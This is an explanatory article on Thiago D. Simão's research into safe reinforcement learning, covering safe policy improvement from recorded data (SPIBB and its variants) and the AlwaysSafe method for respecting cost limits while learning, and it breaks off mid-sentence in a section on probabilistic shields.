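# Thiago D. Simão's research on safe and constrained reinforcement learning

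## Simão's work and the two meanings of safety in it

Thiago D. Simão is a Brazilian-born computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology who works on safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing what happens. This trial and error is harmless in a board game but can do great harm in a car or a steel plant, so Simão looks for methods that let the agent learn without causing such harm. On his homepage, he describes the field as dealing with problems that require a minimum performance and leave no room for catastrophic events.

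Simão took a bachelor's degree at the Federal University of Lavras and a master's degree at the University of São Paulo, where Leliane de Barros supervised him, according to his *short biography*. He then moved to Delft University of Technology for a PhD under Matthijs Spaan. In May 2019 he began an internship at Microsoft Research Montreal with Romain Laroche and Rémi Tachet des Combes. Much of his work with recorded data builds on an algorithm they had just published. He had already joined Nils Jansen's group at Radboud University in Nijmegen when he defended his thesis on 16 January 2023, and he became an assistant professor in Eindhoven that October. The Data and AI cluster's *Members of groups* page still listed him in that post in June 2026.

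Simão's thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is the best single guide to what he means by safety. In it, he uses the word for two separate problems, and most of his later papers address one or the other.

### A car, a policy and a model

A self-driving car crossing town is an example of a reinforcement learning agent. At each moment, the agent observes the state (the car's position, its speed and the surrounding traffic) and picks an action, such as braking or turning. It then receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task, such as minus one for every minute on the road. The action changes the state, and the cycle repeats. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and the effect of a bad decision may only appear much later, as when a wrong turn leads to a traffic jam. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of taking each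 action in each state.

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards $R(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which say how likely the state $s'$ is after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the earlier history of the trip drops out. The value of a policy $\pi$ in a model $M$ is the total reward that it collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for less:

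$$V(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, the best policy can be computed from them. In reinforcement learning they are unknown, so the agent has to learn from experience.

Many of Simão's methods estimate the model explicitly, by counting. Suppose the car has braked hard on a wet road 100 times and skidded 3 times. The estimate is a 3% chance of skidding, but at 95% confidence the same counts fit any true probability between about 1% and 8.5%. Now do this for every state and action, and keep all the models that remain plausible given the data. The result is an uncertainty set, which its designer makes wide enough to contain the true model with high probability. More data shrinks it. (More data does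 nothing about the other kind of uncertainty: even if the chance of a skid is known to be exactly 3%, nobody can say whether the next stop will produce one.)

A pessimistic agent plans for the worst model in its uncertainty set, while an optimistic agent plans for the best one. Optimism draws the agent towards actions it has rarely tried, which speeds up learning. AlwaysSafe, Simão's method for acting safely while learning, combines the two approaches by exploring optimistically with respect to reward while staying cautious about safety.

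All this assumes that the agent sees the state, but often it can't, for example when a parked van hides a pedestrian. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this case by giving the agent observations instead of the state. Memory then helps, because a child who ran behind the van three seconds ago is probably still there.

### Learning from records and learning by acting

An offline agent gets a fixed dataset, such as the logs of a year of trips, and computes a new policy without driving the car. The policy that produced the logs, called the behaviour policy, may be an older hand-written controller or a human driver. An online agent drives the car, sees the results and adjusts its policy. Simão counts an agent as online even if it stores its experiences and learns from them later, as long as it eventually gets feedback from the environment.

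The distinction matters because an online agent tends to correct its mistakes by acting on them, which an offline agent cannot do. R-max, a well-known online algorithm, assigns the highest possible reward to every action that the agent has not tried often enough. The agent then tries the action, learns its actual value, and lowers the estimate. If the same algorithm is run on a fixed dataset, the agent cannot try the action, so the estimate stays high and the resulting policy favors the situations about which the data contain the least. Even without deliberate optimism, an estimate from two or three examples can be far too high by chance, and a method that searches for the highest value will tend to select such estimates.

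Offline learning avoids the costs and dangers of letting a partly trained agent practise on a real system. Simão notes that reinforcement learning algorithms can need millions of interactions to find a good policy. A simulator can provide these interactions, but small errors in it can cause losses on the real system.

### No worse than before

In the abstract of his talk *Reliable Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2026) writes that safety "has many dimensions", ranging from reasonable performance to respect for fixed constraints. (The announcement gives the date as Monday 18 March 2026, but that day was a Wednesday. 18 March was a Monday in 2024.) The offline half of his work concerns reasonable performance.

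Imagine the manager of a system that already runs tolerably well. Someone proposes to replace its policy with one that an algorithm computed from last year's logs. The new policy might be much better, but if there is a real chance that it is much worse, the manager will sensibly leave things alone. Safe policy improvement (SPI) is the formal answer to this worry. The algorithm must return a policy $\pi'$ that, with high probability, is no worse than the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ by more than a stated margin $\zeta$:

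$$V(\pi', M^*) \ge V(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta$$

where $M^*$ is the true environment, which the algorithm never sees.

This standard is relative, so if the old policy drove dangerously, a new one that drives just as dangerously can pass. An algorithm can also meet the standard by returning the behaviour policy unchanged. Simão treats this as a practical problem because earlier SPI algorithms fall back on the behaviour policy almost everywhere when data are scarce or cover only part of the task. The hard part is therefore to improve on that policy with a modest dataset while keeping the guarantee. Two of the thesis's research questions are about this, and a third is whether the guarantee still holds when the behaviour policy is unavailable, as happens when human experts made the decisions.

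### Within a limit

The other meaning of safety is that the agent must keep harm within a limit the designer sets. This limit does not depend on an earlier policy.

Simão's example is again a car. An agent that earns reward for arriving quickly may learn to drive fast enough to endanger its passengers. The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty for speeding from the reward, but then someone has to decide how many minutes a given amount of danger is worth. If the penalty is too small, the car still speeds. If it is too large, the car crawls and the passenger arrives late. Simão prefers to leave the reward alone and add a second signal, the cost, with a limit on it. A model of this kind is a constrained MDP (CMDP), and the task becomes

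$$\max_\pi V_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C(\pi) \le \hat{c}$$

where $V_R$ is the expected total reward of an episode (one trip, say), $V_C$ the expected total cost and $\hat{c}$ the cost limit. The designer sets the limit, and the algorithm works out the trade-off.

A small example from the thesis suggests that a penalty, even one of the right size, would not give the same behaviour as a limit on expected cost. With probability $p$ the agent reaches a state where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, and the other earns no reward and incurs no cost. No other state forces it to incur a cost. The expected cost is $p$ times the probability of choosing the costly action, so when $p$ exceeds the limit $\hat{c}$, the best policy chooses that action with probability $\hat{c}/p$. If half of all trips include an empty road where speeding earns a reward, and the limit is 0.2, the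 car should speed on 40% of those occasions.

Replacing the limit with a penalty does not reliably give the same result. If the penalty is below 1 per unit of cost, the agent always speeds, and the expected cost is 0.5, well over the limit. If it is above 1, the agent never speeds and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 1, the agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to choose 40% over any other rate. In larger tasks, a carefully tuned penalty may come close, but the right size depends on transition probabilities that the agent has yet to learn.

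Under this definition, the car in the example counts as safe even though it speeds on one trip in five, because the limit applies to the average over trips. Simão calls this limit a soft budget constraint. It may be adequate for brake pad wear, but most people would want something stricter for collisions. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which he developed with Qisong Yang and others at Delft, limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead.

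Many algorithms for CMDPs produce a safe policy by the end of training but repeatedly exceed the cost limit along the way. This is acceptable in a perfect simulator, but not when the agent learns on the real system. Simão sets the more demanding goal that the policy in use should respect the cost limit in every episode, including the first.

Neither meaning of safety implies the other. A policy can outperform its predecessor but exceed the cost limit, or stay within the limit but perform worse than its predecessor. Simão encountered both kinds of safety in a simulated steel plant where researchers were testing safe policy improvement (SPI) algorithms. Some actions were plainly bad, such as launching two ladles from the same group at once, which could make them reach the caster together and cause delays. Forbidding those actions outright made the resulting policies more reliable. In his closing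 chapter, Simão names SPI under constraints as a natural next step.

### What an agent has to know beforehand

Simão argues for all this on practical grounds. He writes that a new technology has to be safe and reliable or "it will render itself useless", because nobody will hand driving or medical treatment to a reinforcement learning algorithm without assurances.

His second, stronger claim is that ensuring safety during exploration is infeasible without prior knowledge. An agent that knows nothing about its environment can learn what an action does only by taking it, so it can't know that an action is disastrous beforehand. It needs outside help, such as a teacher who can overrule it, a set of states known to be safe, expert demonstrations or an initial policy that is already safe.

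Simão is a little sceptical about the initial safe policy that many methods start from, because it is not always clear where it would come from. He suggests training an agent in a laboratory, where it may break the rules because someone can always reset the episode, and then transferring the policy to the real world. His publication list includes two papers that follow this up: *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), with Yang and others, and *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), with Markel Zubia and Jansen. The 2025 paper allows for a real world whose dynamics differ from the laboratory's.

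The thesis relies on partial knowledge of the task. A complete model written by an expert would remove most of the difficulty, but if it contained errors, the guarantees would depend on a faulty model. Experts are more likely to know something about structure, such as which variables influence which others. For online safety, Simão assumes more knowledge, namely a concise model of everything that affects the cost, though not of the whole task. He argues that people need to understand the safety issues thoroughly before deploying such a system anyway.

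Much depends on that premise. It seems reasonable for an overheating robot arm, where engineers know the physics, but much less so where accidents come from interactions no one had thought of. Simão concedes that his guarantees may fail when their assumptions do. He proposes that researchers state what knowledge they assume, so that the people responsible for an application can check whether they have it and choose a method accordingly. He expects that deployment will require domain experts and reinforcement learning researchers to work out together which assumptions are reasonable.

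Simão acknowledges that his 2023 thesis contains no experiments on real applications, because showing a statistically significant result for safe policy improvement could take an excessive number of trials. He also suspects that a single batch of old data has limited potential, and recommends methods that alternate between collecting data and improving the policy. He leaves open how to trade off safety against other demands, such as fairness, privacy and transparency.

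Some of the work has since moved closer to use. PrimaVera, a project with a safe reinforcement learning toolkit for asset management, lists Jansen and Simão as contacts and warns that the safety procedures may be costly and will not always improve training speed or the model. Partial observability has become a larger part of Simão's research. In a 2023 workshop talk, *Ensuring the offline reliability and online safety of reinforcement learning agents*, he named it as an obstacle to deployment, along with generalisation and high-dimensional data. In November 2024 he advertised for a PhD student in safe reinforcement learning under partial observability, and several of his 2025 papers concern POMDPs, including robust POMDPs, in which the agent must handle an uncertainty set as well as a hidden state. Simão states no position on wider AI risk or regulation in his thesis, talk abstracts or homepage.

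## Improving a policy from recorded data without making it worse

Much of Simão's offline work builds on SPIBB, an algorithm that Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, where "baseline" means the behaviour policy. SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair (a particular action in a particular state) occurs in the data. If the count is below a threshold $m$, the new policy must give that action the same probability in that state as the behaviour policy did. SPIBB then estimates a model from the counts and redistributes the remaining probability by looking for the best policy in that model.

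Suppose the logs contain 200 visits to a wet junction. The old policy brakes gently with probability 60%, brakes hard with 35% and swerves with 5%, so the logs hold about 120, 70 and 10 examples. With a threshold of 50, there are enough examples of both kinds of braking but too few of swerving. The new policy therefore goes on swerving 5% of the time and puts the other 95% on whichever kind of braking has the higher estimated value. Swerving may look wonderful in those ten examples, or terrible, and the rule ignores both. (A looser variant may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. It has no proof of safety, yet it did better than the original in most of the tests.)

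Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with "basic RL", which estimates the same model but optimises without SPIBB's restriction. They ran both 100,000 times on a gridworld with 25 squares. Basic RL beat the behaviour policy on average, but fairly often it produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from a large dataset. The overestimation described earlier caused these failures, because the behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs averaged at or above the behaviour policy's level, except with a low threshold on the smallest datasets.

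SPIBB also comes with a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy $\pi'$ meets the SPI standard with the margin

$$\zeta = \frac{4\,\varepsilon\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \left[V(\pi',\hat M) - V(\pi_b,\hat M)\right]$$

Here $\hat M$ is the estimated model and $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of any policy's value. The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest tolerable error in the estimated transition probabilities of a well-observed pair, added up over all possible next states. The bracket is the improvement that the estimated model predicts, so a larger predicted gain means a smaller margin. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with the required confidence, the threshold has to be

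$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The alarming factor $2^{|S|}$ comes from the proof. An error in a distribution over next states can sit in any subset of those states, and there are $2^{|S|}$ subsets to rule out. The logarithm tames this to a term that grows in proportion to the number of states.

### Pooling data across states

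Proportional growth is still a problem when several variables describe the state, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Plain SPIBB also ignores structure that many real systems have. Simão gives the example of a building with three rooms, where the first room shares a wall only with the second. The first room's next temperature therefore depends on the current temperatures of the first two rooms but not the third. Plain SPIBB still treats every combination of three temperatures as a separate state and counts the data for each one separately.

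Factored SPI, which Simão and Spaan published in two papers in 2019, keeps separate counts for each variable. To predict the first room's temperature, it pools all records in which the first two rooms had the same temperatures, regardless of the third room's temperature. It then multiplies the predictions for the single variables to get the probability of a complete next state. An action is open to change once every count used in its prediction has reached a threshold. The safety proof still holds, with the permitted error split equally among the variables, but this split makes each threshold grow with the square of the number of variables.

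Pooling also removes a limitation of plain SPIBB. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action in a state, the logs contain no examples of other actions there, so plain SPIBB can never change the policy in that state. Factored SPI can use examples from other states that agree on the relevant variables. Simão tested this on SysAdmin, a simulated ring of eight machines, with a behaviour policy that always took the second-best action, and only the factored algorithms found an improvement.

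In Taxi, a benchmark with 500 states, Simão repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each dataset size. With 50 recorded trajectories (complete runs of the task), the total rewards were:

| Method | Mean | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | -25.91 | -27.09 |
| SPIBB | -24.36 | -26.54 |
| Factored SPIBB | -5.94 | -9.72 |
| Basic RL without structure | -16.43 | -27.24 |
| Basic RL with structure | 5.56 | -4.71 |

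SPIBB hardly improved, while the factored version gained about 20 points. At this dataset size, unrestricted optimisation with the same structure (last row) did better still, even in its bad runs, so most of the gain came from the structure, and copying the old policy reduced performance. Copying the old policy helped when there were only a few trajectories, where both versions of basic RL fell below the behaviour policy and the SPIBB algorithms did not.

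All this assumes that someone knows which variables influence which. The second 2019 paper instead learns this structure from the same data, given only a limit on how many variables can influence each one. One version keeps a list of candidate sets of influencing variables and discards a candidate after enough wrong predictions. In Stock-Trading, a simulated market with six stocks, factored SPIBB needed about 50 trajectories to find the optimal policy when given the structure and 200 when it had to learn it. Plain SPIBB needed 10,000. The gain depends on the task, and in Taxi, whose variables are harder to treat separately, the versions that learned the structure improved slightly more slowly than plain SPIBB.

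### The guarantee in numbers

The thresholds in these experiments were far below the ones in the theorem. SysAdmin has 256 states and 9 actions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives

$$m = \frac{2}{0.1^2}\,\ln\frac{256 \cdot 9 \cdot 2^{256}}{0.05} \approx 200 \times 188.2 \approx 37{,}600$$

Simão used a threshold of 50 examples per state-action pair, the smallest that gave safe results in the tests, which he found by a parameter search. Collecting 37,600 examples of each of the 2,304 pairs would take at least 86.6 million recorded steps, or more than two million episodes of 40 steps. The largest dataset in the experiment had 10,000 episodes.

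Even two million episodes would not give a useful guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error term $4\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is 40 times $V_{\max}$. The values of two policies can differ by at most $2V_{\max}$, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee, even after subtracting the predicted improvement, which is at most another $2V_{\max}$. A threshold of 50 examples per pair corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.7, but two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure. Reducing the error term to a tenth of $V_{\max}$ would take about six billion examples of each pair.

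At these settings, the formal guarantee is vacuous, so Simão observed SPIBB's safety in the experiments but did not prove it. Laroche and colleagues had already treated the threshold as a setting for the user to tune. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) checked the bounds of several provably safe algorithms in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* and concluded that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

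### A tighter bound

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2023) addresses the factor $2^{|S|}$ by replacing each draw that has many possible outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no draws. If an action can lead to any of four states, the first draw decides whether the agent lands in state 1. If not, the second decides whether it lands in state 2, and if not, the third chooses between states 3 and 4. Each intermediate step becomes an auxiliary state with a single action, no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps exactly the same value. Each recorded transition splits into a chain of yes-or-no records in the same way.

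In the transformed model, an action has at most two possible next states, and $2^{|S|}$ shrinks to $2^2 = 4$. The auxiliary states raise the number of states to at most $|S|^2|A|$, but that number sits inside the logarithm without an exponent and costs little. The new threshold is

$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8\,|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

which grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For SysAdmin, it cuts 37,600 to about 4,100. Nobody has to build the larger model, which exists only in the proof, and SPIBB runs as before with a smaller threshold. A second version of the bound treats each yes-or-no draw as a coin flip and uses a sharper interval for the coin's bias, which lowers the threshold further.

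Wienhöft and colleagues tested both versions on three benchmarks, with 1,000 repetitions for each dataset size. They picked a threshold for ordinary SPIBB and found the smaller thresholds that give the same margin under the new bounds. On the gridworld, the coin-flip version began to improve on the behaviour policy with about half as much data as ordinary SPIBB needed. On all three benchmarks, the reduction in data needed roughly matched the reduction in the threshold.

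The margins themselves remained far too wide to mean anything. For a task with 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a $V_{\max}$ of 1, being 90% sure of losing no more than 0.1 still takes over 10 million examples of each pair, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible. (Their formulas give about 100 million for ordinary SPIBB and 21 million for the first new bound. That is a saving of nearly five times. The tenfold saving that the paper mentions for tasks of around a hundred states only arrives at about 250.)

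### When the behaviour policy is unknown

An algorithm that copies the behaviour policy needs access to that policy. In the steel plant simulation, the built-in rule for launching ladles covered only the states that it normally led to, so the algorithm had nothing to copy when the new policy reached other states. Medical logs show what a doctor prescribed, but not the probability of each prescription.

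In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimated the baseline policy from the data. If the doctor chose a drug in 30 of 100 visits to a state, the estimated probability of choosing that drug there is 30%. In a state that never occurs in the data, every action gets the same probability.

Their theorem shows that any algorithm with an SPI guarantee keeps it when the estimated policy replaces the true one, though with slightly lower confidence and a wider margin. The extra error grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs and shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded trajectories. The bound uses the number of trajectories rather than the number of steps because steps within a trajectory depend on each other. No choice of threshold removes this error, and none should, because one could then take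 an empty dataset, pretend that a perfect policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of near-perfection. The error term is also large. With 50 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and 2,000 trajectories, it is about 16 times the maximum reward.

On 250,000 randomly generated tasks, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated policy than with the true one, though its bad runs were worse when the dataset was small. Simão and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate help more than they hurt, because the new policy benefits when the estimate overestimates the probability of a good action, and the algorithm can avoid states where it overestimates the probability of a bad one.

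They also tried Soft-SPIBB, which Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) had proposed in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. It replaces the threshold with an error budget $B$ for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\left|\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\right| \le B$$

The uncertainty $e(s,a)$ is large for rare actions and small for common ones, so the new policy can change a lot where data are plentiful and a little where they are scarce. SPIBB, by contrast, allows either any change or none.

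The hardest test was a simulated helicopter that earns more the closer it gets to one corner of a field, and crashes out if it flies too fast. Its position and speed vary continuously, so exact counting is impossible, and the algorithms used a measure of similarity between states instead. A neural network estimated the behaviour policy from the logs. The table gives the share of 1,000 datasets for which the new policy beat the true behaviour policy:

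| Method | 10,000 transitions | 3,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-SPIBB, true behaviour policy | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural estimate | 99.6% | 76.0% |
| SPIBB, neural estimate | 97.3% | 58.2% |
| Double-DQN | 7.6% | 0.1% |

Double-DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm with no protection against scarce data, performed poorly. Soft-SPIBB with the neural estimate did much better, but with the smaller datasets it still returned a worse policy about one time in four, which is good reason to hesitate before using it with only 3,000 recorded transitions.

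No theorem supports these figures. The theorem above covers only tasks with finitely many states, and Scholl and colleagues showed that the main safety proof for Soft-SPIBB relies on a false assumption. They list Simão and colleagues among those who repeated the claim of safety. The proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast from one step to the next. If a state leads to $n$ final states with equal probability, each final state gets on average only one $n$th of the visits, so its uncertainty is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. With a discount factor above 0.71, two final states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by also requiring the new policy to appear at least as good as the old one in every state, judged by the recorded returns. That version has a valid proof, but the helicopter tests used the original.

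### When the agent cannot see the state

*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) then extended SPIBB to POMDPs, where a good policy usually needs memory. It assumes that the behaviour policy is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory nodes, a rule that picks an action from the current node and observation, and a rule that updates the node. A controller that remembers the last two observations is a simple example.

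The method treats the controller's memory as part of the state. Replaying the logs through the controller gives the memory node at every step. Each pair of memory node and observation then serves as a state in an ordinary MDP, and SPIBB runs on the counts of those pairs. This produces a new controller with the same nodes and update rule but different action probabilities.

This is sound only if finite memory suffices, meaning that every long history of observations and actions is equivalent to some history of at most $k$ observations, with the same expected rewards and the same probabilities for what comes next. Under that assumption, SPIBB's guarantee still holds. The exponent in the bound shrinks from the number of states to the number of observations, because the next observation determines which pair comes next.

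Simão and colleagues tested the method on one task that nearly satisfies the assumption and two that violate it for every $k$. In Maze, which nearly satisfies it, the agent sees only the walls around it, but two observations are almost always enough to work out where it is. SPIBB reliably improved on the behaviour policy there, even with a threshold of 5; only the average of the worst 1% of runs fell below that policy's performance. In the other two tasks, the agent gathers information before acting. It listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one in Tiger, and asks whether the user wants to keep a message in Voicemail. The answers are noisy in both, so each further answer gives the agent more evidence, however many it already has.

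In Voicemail, when the behaviour policy had no memory beyond the current observation, SPIBB settled on a policy that was worse than the behaviour policy, and more data did not help. The behaviour policy chose its actions partly at random, which can make up for some missing memory. SPIBB kept that randomness only while the data counts were below a threshold. Raising the threshold was not enough to fix this, but letting the new policy remember one more observation was.

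### Larger tasks

Ordinary SPIBB computes a policy for every state in advance, which becomes impossible when there are too many states. Monte Carlo tree search avoids this by simulating possible futures from the current state only. Simão and others combined it with SPIBB in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2023), and a journal article on tree search and policy iteration followed in November 2025. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs*, a 2024 paper on Simão's publication list, covers teams of agents, where each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions.

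## Acting safely while the model is still being learned: AlwaysSafe, shielding and robust anytime learning

An online agent takes risks while it is still learning, whereas an offline algorithm can do no harm until someone deploys its policy. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) therefore requires every policy the agent uses during training, not just the final one, to respect the cost limit.

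### Why optimistic learners exceed the limit

OptCMDP, an algorithm that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta published in 2020, learns a constrained MDP (CMDP) optimistically. Before each episode, it builds an uncertainty set from the data so far and picks the most favourable model in it, with the highest plausible rewards, lowest plausible costs and most favourable transition probabilities. It then computes the best policy that respects the cost limit in that model and runs it for one episode. Efroni and colleagues proved a bound on the total excess cost over training, but the algorithm can still exceed the limit, and it tends to do so early, when the uncertainty set is widest.

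The thesis's small example with a limit on expected cost also shows how this happens. The agent reaches state A with probability $p = 0.9$ and state B otherwise. Only the costly action earns a reward of 1 in A, and only the free action earns it in B. With a cost limit of 0.1, the best policy takes the costly action in A with probability $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.111$ and never in B, for an expected reward of 0.2.

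Now suppose the agent's estimate of $p$ is exactly right, at 0.9, but has a margin of error of 0.1, so any value from 0.8 to 1 is plausible. An optimistic agent assumes 0.8, because fewer visits to A mean less cost. It then takes the costly action with probability $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, and its true expected cost is $0.9 \times 0.125 = 0.1125$, which is 12.5% over the limit.

### A smaller model of what can go wrong

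AlwaysSafe avoids this by using an abstract model that an expert supplies beforehand and that keeps only what affects the cost. For a robot arm that can overheat, the cost depends on how often the motor has run in the last hour, not on what the arm is reaching for, so the expert can merge all states that differ only in the target.

Let $\phi(s)$ be the abstract state to which state $s$ belongs. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ may share an abstract state only if, for every action $a$ and every abstract state $\bar s$,

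$$C(s_1,a) = C(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar s)} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar s)} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

Merged states must have the same costs and must lead to each abstract state with the same probability, but their rewards may differ. The abstract model then gives the exact expected cost of any policy that treats merged states alike.

A factored model makes such a merger easy to find. The expert starts with the variables on which the cost directly depends, then repeatedly adds the variables that influence those already included, until there are no more to add. Simão proves that dropping the remaining variables satisfies the condition. If every variable influences the cost, the expert cannot drop any and has to supply the transition probabilities of the whole task.

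In the small example, A and B merge into one state because the costly action has cost 1 in both. The abstract model doesn't contain $p$, so uncertainty about $p$ cannot affect it.

### Two policies and a test

Before an episode, AlwaysSafe solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The variable $y_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$ and takes action $a$, and $z_t(\bar s,a)$ is the same for an abstract state. Two of the constraints are

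$$z_t(\bar s,a) = \sum_{s \in \phi^{-1}(\bar s)} y_t(s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t,\bar s,a} z_t(\bar s,a)\,\bar C(\bar s,a) \le \hat c$$

where $\bar C$ is the cost in the abstract model. The first ties the two models together, and the second applies the cost limit in the abstract one. In addition, $y$ has to fit some model in the uncertainty set, while $z$ has to fit the known abstract model. Within these constraints, the program maximises an optimistic estimate of the reward.

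The solution yields two policies. Dividing each $z_t(\bar s,a)$ by its sum over all actions gives the abstract policy, which is safe regardless of what the agent has learned, because its expected cost is computed from a known model. In the example, this policy treats A and B identically, so it takes the costly action with probability 0.1 in both. Its expected cost is 0.1, and its expected reward is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, although 0.2 is possible.

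Doing the same with $y$ gives the full policy, which can distinguish A from B but may depend on a favourable guess about $p$. In the example, it is the optimistic policy with probability 0.125. AlwaysSafe therefore tests it with another linear program, which finds the model in the uncertainty set where this policy has the highest expected cost. Here that model has $p = 1$ and the expected cost is 0.125, so the policy fails this test.

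The simplest version of AlwaysSafe then uses the abstract policy. In this example it would do so for ever, since the best policy uses the whole limit and even a little uncertainty makes it fail. A better version tries again with a tighter limit $\beta\hat c$. The factor $\beta$ starts at 1, and each failed test lowers it:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta - \alpha\,\frac{\text{worst-case cost} - \hat c}{\hat c}$$

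With the step size $\alpha = 0.5$ that Simão used, $\beta$ settles at 0.8 in the example. The tightened limit is 0.08, so the full policy takes the costly action in A with probability $0.08/0.8 = 0.1$ and stays within the original limit even if $p$ is 1. It earns 0.19, which is more than the abstract policy earns. Its reward approaches 0.2 as data narrow the range for $p$. If no policy can meet the tightened limit, AlwaysSafe falls back on the abstract policy.

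Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, AlwaysSafe never uses a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the uncertainty set does not contain the true model. The theorem covers only safety. In experiments, the algorithm also ended up with the best policy, though not in every task.

The limit still applies only to the average over episodes, and the theorem holds only if the abstract model is correct. If the expert had entered a cost of 0.5 for the costly action instead of 1, the abstract policy would take that action with probability 0.2 and incur twice the permitted cost. AlwaysSafe has no step to correct such a mistake. Simão leaves approximate abstract models to future work.

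### What happened in the tests

Simão ran each algorithm 100 times in each of five small environments, two of which appear only in the thesis. AlwaysSafe stayed within the cost limit in all of them. (The plots show averages over the runs, so they could hide an occasional run slightly over the limit.)

In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid of 24 squares and incurs a cost for walking near a cliff. OptCMDP and a simpler learner that was optimistic only about reward both exceeded the cost limit for hundreds of the 5,000 episodes. AlwaysSafe also lost less reward during training, since the cost limit kept it away from a drop with a penalty of 100. But the comparison favored AlwaysSafe, because it knew all the transition probabilities from the start. Both coordinates of the agent's position affect the cost, so the abstract model was the full model.

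In the Taxi task, here on a grid of four squares, running out of fuel has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 0. AlwaysSafe never ran out of fuel, but it also never found the best policy. A limit of 0 cannot be tightened, so the agent had to keep using the abstract policy, which ignores the passenger's location and destination. The other algorithms ran out of fuel in early episodes but later learned to solve the task.

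Caution did not always prevent AlwaysSafe from exploring. In a 20-step chain with small rewards along the way and a large one at the end, it found the best policy without exceeding the cost limit. Ordinary Q-learning, which has no such limit, never found that policy.

When data are scarce, tightening can go too far and produce a full policy that gets less reward than the abstract one. Simão tried setting a minimum for $\beta$, below which the agent uses the abstract policy. In a task with three states, a minimum between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best, but 0.99 was worse than no minimum because the agent kept the abstract policy for too long. He found no principled way to choose the minimum.

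The experiments also used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. For an estimated probability $\hat p$ after $n$ tries, the interval extended $1/n + \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ in each direction. After 100 tries, such an interval misses a true probability of 0.9 about one time in five. The abstract policy is safe regardless. The full policy was safe in the tests, but the theorem does not guarantee its safety at these settings.

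The linear program also becomes large, because it needs a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and time step. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lists AlwaysSafe among the methods that are safe throughout learning but hard to scale. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, uses a cautious policy that is already safe instead of an abstract model, and switches to that policy when the predicted cost is at risk of exceeding the budget. SOOPER has worked on real hardware, but it needs an initial safe policy, and Simão asks in his thesis where such a policy would come from.

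### Blocking single actions

A shield also uses a model of what can go wrong, but it judges each action separately. Simão is not an author of the main papers on shielding. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018, and Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues described probabilistic ones in 2020. (The link to Simão is easy to misread, since PrimaVera's *Performance, cost, and risk* page lists a 2023 shielding paper by Carr and colleagues next to AlwaysSafe.)

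To build a probabilistic shield, the designer marks the unsafe states and chooses a lookahead of $h$ steps and a tolerated risk $\theta$. For every state and action, a program called a model checker computes the highest probability of staying safe for the next $h$ steps, assuming the safest possible choices after that action. The shield allows the actions

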